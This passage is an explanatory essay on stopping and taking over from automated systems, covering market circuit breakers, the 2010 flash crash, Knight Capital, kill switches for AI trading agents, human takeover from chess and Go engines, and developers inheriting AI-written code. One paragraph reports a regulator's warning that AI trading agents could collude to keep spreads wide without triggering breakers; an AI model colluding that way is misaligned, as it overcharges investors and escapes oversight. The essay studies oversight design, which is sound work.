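Under the exchanges' joint LULD Plan, the band extends 5% either side of the reference price for most large companies' shares and 10% for most others. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell drops to the bottom of the band and traders do not fill or cancel the orders there within 15 seconds, the stock's home exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five. An earlier version, from June 2010, paused trading in a stock for five minutes after its price had moved 10% in five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The bands are meant to prevent the kind of bad trades that triggered the earlier rule.

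The bands limit how fast a price can move but not how far. A share that loses 2% every five minutes stays close to its recent average, so it never reaches the edge of a 5% band. After an hour it has lost 21.5% (1 − 0.98¹²) without triggering a pause. Only the market-wide breaker responds to a slow fall, and only if the whole index is falling.

A paused stock reopens with an auction on its home exchange, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. The exchange collects orders and finds the single price at which the most shares can trade. If buyers want 300 shares at up to $24 and another 500 at up to $23, while sellers offer 600 at $23 or more, the stock reopens at $23, because 600 shares can trade at that price and only 300 at $24. Being faster gives a trader little advantage, because all the trades happen at the same moment and price.

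European Union Delegated Regulation 2017/589 also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have their own "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. Cancelling orders does not undo trades already made, so the regulation also requires another way to manage the remaining positions.

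### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-known pause lasted five seconds. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report on what followed. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If other traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If they panicked and passed contracts back and forth, raising volume to 80,000, it would try to sell 7,200.

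Trading volume rose about eightfold, and the price of the E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, offers to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number that morning. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, reports that traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4%.

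Nobody had found or removed the cause of the fall. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original algorithm kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. The five-second pause was also too short for a person to work out what several thousand algorithms were doing. It could work without understanding or skill from the people in the market, as long as enough buyers, human or automatic, returned.

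Kirilenko and colleagues could see which account was behind each trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few offers at each price before slower traders could. They recommend short pauses with a coordinated reopening, which would make traders supply offers together instead of racing each other.

The recovery is weaker evidence for the pause than it looks, because a breaker acts when the price is falling unusually fast, and some of those falls would reverse anyway. The market had not returned to normal either. FIA, the futures industry's association, reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon closed but that far fewer offers were waiting than before. The pause also covered only one contract, and between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities took place at prices at least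 60% away from their 2:40 levels. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a big news event.

### Knight Capital without a stop

The exchange had a stop in place in 2010, but two years later Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had none for its own order router. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, describes the failure step by step.

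Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In July 2012 the company installed new code on it, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, which still had a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the marker that had once switched that function on, so on 1 August, orders meant for the new code activated the old function. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares already bought or sold and had not retested the function, so the server kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled.

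The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. Staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

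Knight had no procedure for stopping the router, and its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. They looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The earlier version was no longer safe, because incoming orders still carried the marker and now activated the old function on those servers too. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Stopping the router in the first five minutes would probably have saved most of that, even if nobody yet knew what was wrong.

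It would still have left Knight with positions to close. When the orders stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. But the records showed what it had bought and sold, and it could close the positions afterwards, at a loss.

Rules alone had not prevented the failure at Knight. Since July 2011 an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate about its controls in March 2012. The company's reviewers checked that existing controls worked but never considered whether the router might malfunction. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

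### When the pause causes trouble

On 24 August 2015, American stocks plunged at the open after a sharp fall in Chinese shares. The limit up-limit down mechanism paused trading 1,278 times that day, in 471 stocks and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which trade like a share but hold a basket of other shares. Traders value such a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. With some of those shares paused or not yet open, they could not do this with confidence, and some funds sold for much less than their holdings were worth. Each pause followed the rules for its own security but removed a price that traders needed to value others. The exchanges later changed their reopening auctions to deal with heavily one-sided orders.

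A staff study in the SEC's *White Papers* also raises doubts about the bands. It found that many pauses occurred in less actively traded stocks and that a large share came at the start of the day, when prices are naturally unsettled. The data suggested that clearly erroneous trades, which the bands might have been expected to prevent, had not become less common.

China's market-wide breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5% and trading paused. Within minutes of reopening, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% about two minutes after trading resumed, so the market was open for roughly a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the breaker from the next day.

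Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which investors sell faster as a halt approaches and so help trigger it. An investor who might need to sell that day has a reason to do so before trading stops. The Chinese thresholds made this reason unusually strong, because a market that reopened 5% down was only two percentage points from closing until the next day. In the United States, the first and second thresholds are six points apart, and reaching the second halts trading for only another 15 minutes.

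Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing work out the effect mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. Nobody can sell while the market is closed, so an optimist with borrowed money could be ruined if the price is much lower when trading resumes. Optimists therefore have to sell shares to pay off their loans before a halt, and the price falls until the pessimists are willing to buy them.

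A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how a circuit breaker affects prices before it triggers. Suppose optimists think a share is worth $100 and pessimists think it is worth $90. If optimists have nine tenths of the money, the share normally trades near $99, but at the moment of a halt it must fall to about $90. Traders anticipate this, so the price drops and becomes more volatile as it nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. If the money is evenly divided, the normal price is about $95 and the drop is smaller, so in the model the breaker, oddly, does the most harm when pessimists hold little of the money.

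However, the model leaves out the main argument for a breaker, which is that buyers need time to arrive. It shows how a halt can do harm, but not whether the harm exceeds the benefit.

The magnet effect is difficult to measure in real markets because a market that has fallen 6% has usually had bad news, and might well have fallen to 7% without any breaker. Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) found a good comparison in futures on Japan's Nikkei index, which traded in both Osaka and Singapore under different price limits. When prices came close to Osaka's stricter limit, Osaka's price was not pulled below Singapore's, but some of the trading moved to Singapore. Cho and colleagues (2003), however, found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limit, though they found only weak evidence of the same effect towards the lower limit.

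As the pandemic spread in 2020, the American market-wide breaker paused trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time at the 7% threshold. On the 16th it did so within seconds of the opening. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts and found no significant magnet effect. Some of the group's members run the breaker, and four halts are a small sample, but the finding agrees with the Nikkei comparison. The SEC made the breaker permanent in 2022 (*Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval*). The studies suggest a small magnet effect where thresholds are far apart and the first pause is short, but they do not rule out a large one under rules like China's.

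The pauses of March 2020 did not stop prices from falling. The S&P 500 ended 12 March down 9.5% and 16 March down 12%, since investors had good reason to expect a deep recession. South Korea had a similar experience in 2026. On 6 November, its main share index was down more than 8% three minutes after the market opened, and the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). The fifth had come only on 26 June, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). A pause can correct a price that fell because buyers were briefly missing, but it can only make the fall more orderly if buyers now think companies are worth less.

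### Breakers for AI traders

In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asks whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden says trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond in the same way to the same events could amplify a market fall. The Bank is running simulations with other central banks to find out which design features lead agents to herd. Breeden also says that having a human in the loop for every action of an AI agent is unlikely to be realistic.

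Other Bank officials have similar concerns. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for a kill switch in September. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

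Existing breakers would catch some of these failures. They respond to prices, so they work the same way whether the sellers are people, simple algorithms or language models, and they do not run on the computers of the firms they stop. This gives them the independence that a human fallback also needs. But they miss any failure that does not move prices sharply. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the same committee, warned that trading agents could collude. Agents that colluded to keep the gap between buying and selling prices too wide could overcharge investors for years without setting off a breaker.

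Switching off a particular AI model carries a different risk. If a regulator does this while trading continues, and the model supplies 60% of the market's offers to buy, only 40% of those offers remain to absorb the next large sale. This would recreate the problem of May 2010, when too few buyers were left. It would be safer to pause the whole market first, disable the model, and reopen with an auction that shows whether enough other buyers remain.

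### Where a pause is enough

A pause is enough in a market for practical reasons, which engineers can look for in other systems. A closed market can wait, although an investor who needs cash that afternoon may suffer. In a reactor, by contrast, the fuel can overheat even after shutdown. The state of the market is on record, so everyone can find out what they own and owe. Exchanges are used to reopening, because they open every morning and hold auctions every day. NYSE also describes a backup in which one exchange can hold the closing auction for another that has failed.

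Some uses of AI share these features. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so they can stop the run, look for a fault and continue from the last good copy, though they lose some computing time. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications can leave them in a queue for a day if it tells the applicants and has enough staff for the backlog. In both cases people can take as long as they need to understand the problem, without having to match the machine's speed.

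An AI agent that acts in the outside world is harder to pause, even when its task is not urgent. An agent booking a holiday, for example, may have paid for the flights but not yet for the hotel. Stopping it does no immediate damage, but the ticket may not be refundable and the room may be gone by the time it resumes. If the agent has sent a payment and not received confirmation, restarting it carelessly could pay twice, much as Knight's router kept filling orders it had already filled. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* treats completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery. A designer can make recovery easier by having the agent record each action before and after taking it, and by giving every payment a unique number so that the bank rejects a duplicate.

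A pause is also a poor fallback when only one side stops. A circuit breaker stops both buyers and sellers, so neither gains an advantage. If a company pauses the AI that defends its network, attackers can keep using theirs. The company would need a simpler automatic defence that keeps running, or a way to disconnect its most important systems until the AI is working again.

Companies can test for these differences before they rely on a pause. They could stop an agent at random points in a realistic task, leave it for an hour, restart it, and count the duplicated, lost and half-finished actions. Stopping it only between tasks would not show what happens when a pause interrupts its work.

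## Taking over from a superhuman chess or Go engine

A person who replaces a chess engine halfway through a game has to make the next move from the position it left, which makes this a takeover in the strict sense. Strong programs can estimate the chance of winning from any position, so researchers can also repeat the takeover thousands of times and score every attempt, which nobody has done in a plant.

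### How far ahead the engines are

The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. A win counts as one point and a draw as half, and, as Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), a player's expected score depends only on the difference in ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Very few people ever reach a rating of 2800. A player who does faces a D of 800 against an engine rated 3600, and can expect 1 ÷ (1 + 10²) = 1/101 of a point per game, or roughly two draws and 98 defeats in a hundred games. The gap is wider in Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human ratings below 3,900 and the program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, which gives the human about one point in 1,600 games. Rating differences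 this large are only rough, since the engines get their ratings by playing each other.

That 1% is for playing a whole game against the engine. Somebody who takes over from the engine inherits its lead and may face a much weaker opponent. They need to play the position well enough to keep that lead.

### Strong engines with weak partners

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) looked for the best partner for a much weaker chess player. Their weak player was Maia 1100, a program trained on human games to choose the moves that a person rated about 1100 would make. A person with that rating is in roughly the bottom fifth of players on the website Lichess. The strong player was a small version of Leela, an open-source counterpart to DeepMind's AlphaZero, and it plays at about 3050.

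Hamade and colleagues used two formats. In the tag-team format, each side has a strong and a weak player, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them makes it. The two cannot consult. They compare this format to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over control at any moment. In hand-and-brain chess, the strong player names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak player chooses a move with it.

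They then built three alternatives to Leela. Tree searches ahead using only Maia, so it models every player as making human-like moves. Expector looks two half-moves ahead (one move by each side) and averages over the players who might make them. Attuned is Leela after further training on games between mixed teams. Each was paired with a Maia for at least 1,000 games against a team of Leela and another Maia. The table gives each team's share of the points, where 50% means the teams were equal.

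| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% or 4.5%, depending on version |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

Tree lost almost every ordinary game against Leela, yet its team beat Leela's team in both formats. Weakness alone did not help, since a second Maia made a terrible partner. The three engines did better because they accounted for the player who might move next. A move that is best for Leela may depend on a precise follow-up that Maia will not find. In the tag-team games, Expector gave up 0.21 percentage points more of the chance of winning per move than Leela did, but its partner gave up 0.84 points less per move than Leela's partner.

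Part of that success came from setting traps for the other team's Maia. Expector scored 62.5% when Hamade and colleagues made it concentrate on traps, and 57% when they made it concentrate on helping its own partner. A plant has no opposing team to trap, so 57% is the better guide to what an optimizer could gain by leaving its operator manageable states. The format is also easier than a real takeover, because with a coin toss before every move, the weak player makes only two moves in a row on average before the strong one returns.

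An engine that suited one partner did not always suit another. Tree was designed to partner the Maia trained on players rated 1100, and its tag-team score fell to 41.5% with the Maia trained on players rated 1900. Expector scored only 44% with a weak conventional engine that was about as strong as Maia 1100 but played in a different style. Expector did better with imitations of 23 individual people, and its team clearly beat Leela's with 18 of them. If the same holds in plants, one crew's successful takeover is limited evidence that the next crew would succeed.

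### People playing on from a machine's move

All these partners were programs, but *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) tested people. In its experiment, a machine inserts a single move into a game and the person plays on alone. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, chooses the move that is best if perfect play follows. The paper's own method, Valuemax, chooses the move with the best expected result if a player of that person's rating makes all the later moves.

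An example with invented numbers shows how the two can differ. Suppose move A wins 95% of the time if the player finds the right follow-up and 20% of the time otherwise. The player finds it 4 times in 10. Move B wins 75% of the time with the right follow-up and 50% without it, and the player finds it 9 times in 10.

A: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.50

B: 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.725

Stockfish would choose A, but the person should prefer B.

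Twenty club players finished 600 games against a program that imitated a human opponent, with each game starting just after the inserted move. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax's moves than after Stockfish's, and the difference was more than 35 percentage points among the weakest. The strongest players did equally well after both, although the simulations had predicted a difference of at least 20 points. These players apparently handled the positions Stockfish left them better than the model used to simulate them did.

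The researchers had picked positions where they expected a large difference. In simulations from random positions, Valuemax's advantage was a little over 2 points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 for those rated 2400. So most of an engine's moves leave positions that people can handle about as well as any others, but a few leave positions they are likely to ruin. A plant that tested takeovers only at random moments could easily miss the dangerous ones.

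Valuemax also lost its advantage when the machine made more of the moves. For simulated players rated 2400, it was better only while the machine made up to about 5% of them. As that share grew, Stockfish's stronger moves eventually became worth more, because the machine would often play the follow-up. A plant's optimizer makes nearly all the decisions, so a score based on average yield will favour settings that suit the optimizer. Keeping the plant in states that people can manage therefore requires an explicit limit, just as keeping it in states that allow a safe shutdown does.

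### Difficulty, skill and time

Anderson and colleagues measured how well a position's difficulty, the player's skill and the time left each predict a mistake. They used endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved, so they could define a blunder exactly: a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by strong players in international tournaments.

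Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential β, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 18 of 20 possible moves are blunders, β is 0.9. A simple formula fits the results well:

blunder rate = β ÷ (c − (c − 1)β)

In this formula, c is how many times likelier a player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. It is about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. The formula gives amateurs a blunder rate of about 3% when β is 0.3 and about 38% when β is 0.9. For tournament players, the rate is about 8% when β is 0.9, so they blunder more often in dangerous positions than amateurs do in fairly safe ones.

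The researchers then tried to predict individual blunders from a sample in which half the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of the players | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All three | 75% |

Skill still mattered, since predictions based on ratings alone were correct 62% of the time when different people faced exactly the same position. But positions varied much more in danger than players did in skill. This matters for takeovers because the machine determines the person's starting position. Keeping an optimizer out of states where most responses are wrong may prevent more errors than giving operators extra training.

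The result for time is less useful for plants. Each player had three minutes for the whole game, and the blunder rate hardly changed once a player had more than about ten seconds left. But a player can see six pieces at a glance, while an operator may need several minutes to find out what a plant is doing.

Blunder potential looks at one move, but a takeover may require several good moves in a row. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, models the chance of finding each best move as

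p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is how much better the best move is than the second best, in hundredths of a pawn, and Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably notice. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at 100 for beginners and 10 for experts. If the best move is half a pawn better at each of eight half-moves, a beginner follows the whole line about 2% of the time (0.62⁸) and an expert about 95% (0.993⁸). These figures come from a model, and they exaggerate the danger, because a player who picks the second-best move here loses only half a pawn. They show how soon a person will leave the engine's plan, which is harmless if the alternatives are nearly as good.

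### The lead a grandmaster needs

In an odds match, the engine starts without one of its pieces, so the results show how large a lead a person needs to hold out against it. A knight is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. Versions of Leela trained for such games have played Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, and the grandmaster Awonder Liang. The results come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

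| Player | Lead | Speed | Result for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Lost 14–2 |
| Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | Lost 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | Queen | Bullet, faster than blitz | Drew the match |
| Liang | Knight | Blitz and slower | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |

With an extra rook, Nakamura scored 32%, which is the expected score under the Elo formula for a player rated about 130 points below the opponent. Fourteen games are a small sample, and the engine had received better hardware before that match.

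Liang's result shows how much time can matter. Liang lost six of the ten games in which each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, but won one and drew three of the four slower games. Extra time made little difference in simple endgames, but a player has far more to work out with nearly all the pieces on the board.

A person with a large material lead can still lose to a superhuman engine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that nobody who started with an extra rook won a game with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept the position complicated until the players who lost overlooked something. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) announced a $300 prize for the first titled player rated over 2500 to come out ahead over 30 games in which Leela gave up its queen for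 a knight.

These matches probably overstate the margin a plant operator needs, because a change in the feed does not exploit the operator's weaknesses as Leela does. The operator also only has to reach a safe state, which is closer to a draw than a win, and Liang avoided defeat in 8 of the 14 games. But the grandmasters had studied their almost normal starting position all their lives, and an operator would not know an optimizer's settings that well.

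### The blind spot in KataGo

People are not always worse judges than the engine. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect until it was too late. KataGo still lost 72% of games when it searched ten million positions per move.

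The attacking program plays badly otherwise, and amateurs can beat it. People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, an expert player, used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot. The weakness proved hard to remove. KataGo's developer trained the program on examples of the attack, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 56% of games against the retrained program, even when KataGo searched deeply.

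This partly answers Bainbridge's question of why a person should ever overrule a machine that does the job better. People and engines make different mistakes, so a person in reserve may notice a doomed group that the engine has missed. But a person who is free to overrule the engine will also overrule good moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engine makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 moves, and that the person objects to 9 in 10 of these mistakes and to 1 in 20 of the sound moves. In 1,000 moves the person would make about 0.9 correct objections and 50 wrong ones, so about 98% of the objections would be wrong.

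Evidence on teams of people and AI supports the same conclusion. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance on average, but the combination did no better than the stronger partner alone. A narrow rule for when to take over should work better than a general right to overrule the engine. For example, a Go player might take over only when a large ring of stones is running out of empty points. Writing such a rule requires knowing the engine's weakness, and it took another program to find KataGo's.

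### What people have learned from engines

Professional Go players have improved, not declined, since engines surpassed them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to score 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available.

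Memorizing the engines' moves cannot fully explain this. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in earlier records, yet play between moves 21 and 50 improved too. Moves that differed from the engine's choice also got better. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes stronger evidence than the timing alone that AI was the cause. Players with access to the new programs improved significantly, while players in the Korean Army, who had no access, did not. The review puts the gain at about two percentage points in under two years, with younger players improving more.

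In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, learned ideas taken from inside an engine. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the plans it chose from those it rejected. They kept patterns that they could teach to a weaker version of AlphaZero and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. The grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles.

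All four players improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the teaching and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since the sample was tiny and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Even if the whole gain came from the teaching, some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the engine's moves after being taught, with plenty of time to think.

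These studies suggest that operators can learn some of the skill of running a plant at the optimizer's settings, even if they never had it. But Go professionals study with engines and then play their own games without them. Operators who watch an optimizer don't get that practice, and they may not get to study its choices either unless the company sets aside time for it. They could train as the players do by running a simulator from the optimizer's usual settings and then comparing their actions with the optimizer's.

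### What a game leaves out

Taking over is easier in a game than in a plant, so a person's success in a game is weak evidence of whether an operator would cope. A chess position doesn't change until somebody moves, though the clock runs. A distillation column keeps heating or flooding while the operator thinks, and an adjustment may take an hour to have its full effect. The rules of chess also never change, and the board shows the whole position, while an operator may have to work out whether a sensor is faulty.

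A lost game also harms nobody, so researchers can let people fail as often as necessary. Hamade and colleagues could interrupt their engines at random throughout training. Plant engineers could do the same in a simulator by handing the process to a model of an operator and penalizing the optimizer when the model fails. That model would be hard to make realistic, because the cooling trials produced only a few dozen handovers from the AI per building, whereas Narayanan and colleagues trained their model on 256 million positions from human games.

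## Programmers taking over code written by AI

The text of a computer program, like a chess position, does not change while a person thinks about it. General-purpose AI already does much of the work in software, and companies still expect people to step in. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

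A developer who takes over code written by AI needs the code to be in a workable state and the skill to work on it. Researchers have tested these two requirements separately.

### Changing code that AI helped to write

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with AI help is harder or easier for other developers to extend. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. They submitted 39 working solutions written with AI assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and 37 written without. In the second phase, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions without using AI. Of these, 40 were randomly assigned code that AI had helped to write, and 35 were assigned code written by hand. About 95% of participants across both phases were professionals.

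The developers who took over AI-assisted code needed a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others. Times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in an automatic score for the maintainability of the finished code, or in how much of it the developers' tests covered.

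This is evidence against pessimism. If AI assistants wrote code that only another AI could follow, skilled people working by hand should have struggled with it, and they did not. Borg and colleagues suggest that assistants tend to write in standard ways, so the next reader meets fewer surprises. Language models learn from code that people wrote, but nothing in an optimizer's training to save steam pushes it to run a column as a person would.

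The study could reliably detect only large differences, because its second phase had 75 people instead of the planned 128. The task was also small. The application started with about 2,500 lines of code, the median developer in the second phase added fewer than 100, and one reported that the actual changes had probably taken less than five minutes. The experiment took place in late 2024, before AI agents that write large systems on their own were common, so nobody had to find an urgent fault in such a system.

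In the first phase, no developer working by hand added more than 660 lines, but four AI users added over 2,000 each, which may be a sign of what is to come. One of the four added 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a ready-made library. Borg and colleagues worry more about this growth in volume than about the quality of individual files. They also note that theirs may be one of the last large samples of developers whose work AI had not yet fundamentally changed. The developers who took over capably had learned to program by hand, like the former manual operators on whom the automated plants Bainbridge described relied.

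### Learning a new tool with AI help

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers still learn a skill when AI helps them. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

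According to Anthropic, the group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it scored 67%. The paper's raw gap of 4.15 points out of 27 is smaller, at about 15 percentage points. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.010). The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group's scores fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill that matters most when somebody has to take over broken code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

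Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who had it write everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so the more curious or able developers may simply have asked better questions.

The study measured what people learned in an hour, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced developers lose skills they already have, as the Polish endoscopists may have. It is more relevant to operators who never had the skill, who may be common in software. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, 36.9% described using AI to take on work that had been beyond their reach, so some of them may now be responsible for code they could not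 have written.

### Repairing an app after losing the AI

The experiment in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) came closest to staging a real takeover. It gave 78 students and recent graduates of coding courses 90 minutes to build an app for choosing university courses. A third of them worked by hand, a third used Claude freely, and the rest could add Claude's code to the app only after explaining to a second AI's satisfaction how the code worked.

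The experimenter then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each app. The app no longer waited for the server to confirm an enrolment, so a course could appear on the student's list and then vanish when the page reloaded. Participants had 30 minutes to fix this by hand.

| How they built the app | Average score of the app | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 65% | 18 of 26 |
| With AI, freely | 92% | 6 of 26 |
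| With AI, explaining its code | 89% | 16 of 26 |

The people who worked by hand had built less of the app, so the fairest comparison is between the two groups that used AI. Their apps were about equally good, but those who had to explain the code were more than twice as likely to repair it. They had also spent about 16 minutes longer building the app.

Professionals would probably have done better, and a developer who loses one assistant can often turn to another, if one is available and can find the fault. But the result should make managers wary of judging a team's readiness to take over by what it produces with AI. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found the same problem with logic puzzles, where people's scores with AI help overestimated how well they would do without it.

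### Going back to an earlier version

Outside the experiment, most of the participants who failed could have fixed their apps in a minute. The planted fault consisted of changes to code that had worked. Developers normally keep their code in a version control system, which stores each set of changes, so they could have restored the last working copy without understanding the fault. This is called a rollback, and it requires little more of the person than noticing the problem and knowing which copy worked. Operators can't restore a physical plant, such as a distillation column, to an earlier state in this way.

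Software has other advantages over a plant. Developers can copy a program and try repairs on the copy, so a failed repair wastes only time. They can read all of its code, whereas an operator cannot look inside a hot vessel. They can also often switch it off safely while they think, though not if a hospital or a power grid depends on it.

A stored history also helps to locate a fault. If the fault entered somewhere in the last n changes and a test can detect it, a developer can test the version halfway back, discard the half that cannot contain the fault, and repeat:

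tests needed ≈ log₂ n

AI has greatly increased the volume of code. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Eight times as many changes add only three tests to a binary search, which takes about 10 tests for 1,000 changes and 13 for 8,000.

Reading code does not scale well. Suppose a developer can carefully read 200 lines an hour. Keeping up with 100 new lines a day takes half an hour, but keeping up with 800 takes four hours, half the working day. Teams that cannot spare the time will accept code that nobody has read closely.

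Speed also makes it harder to undo a fault once somebody has found it, because other changes pile up on top:

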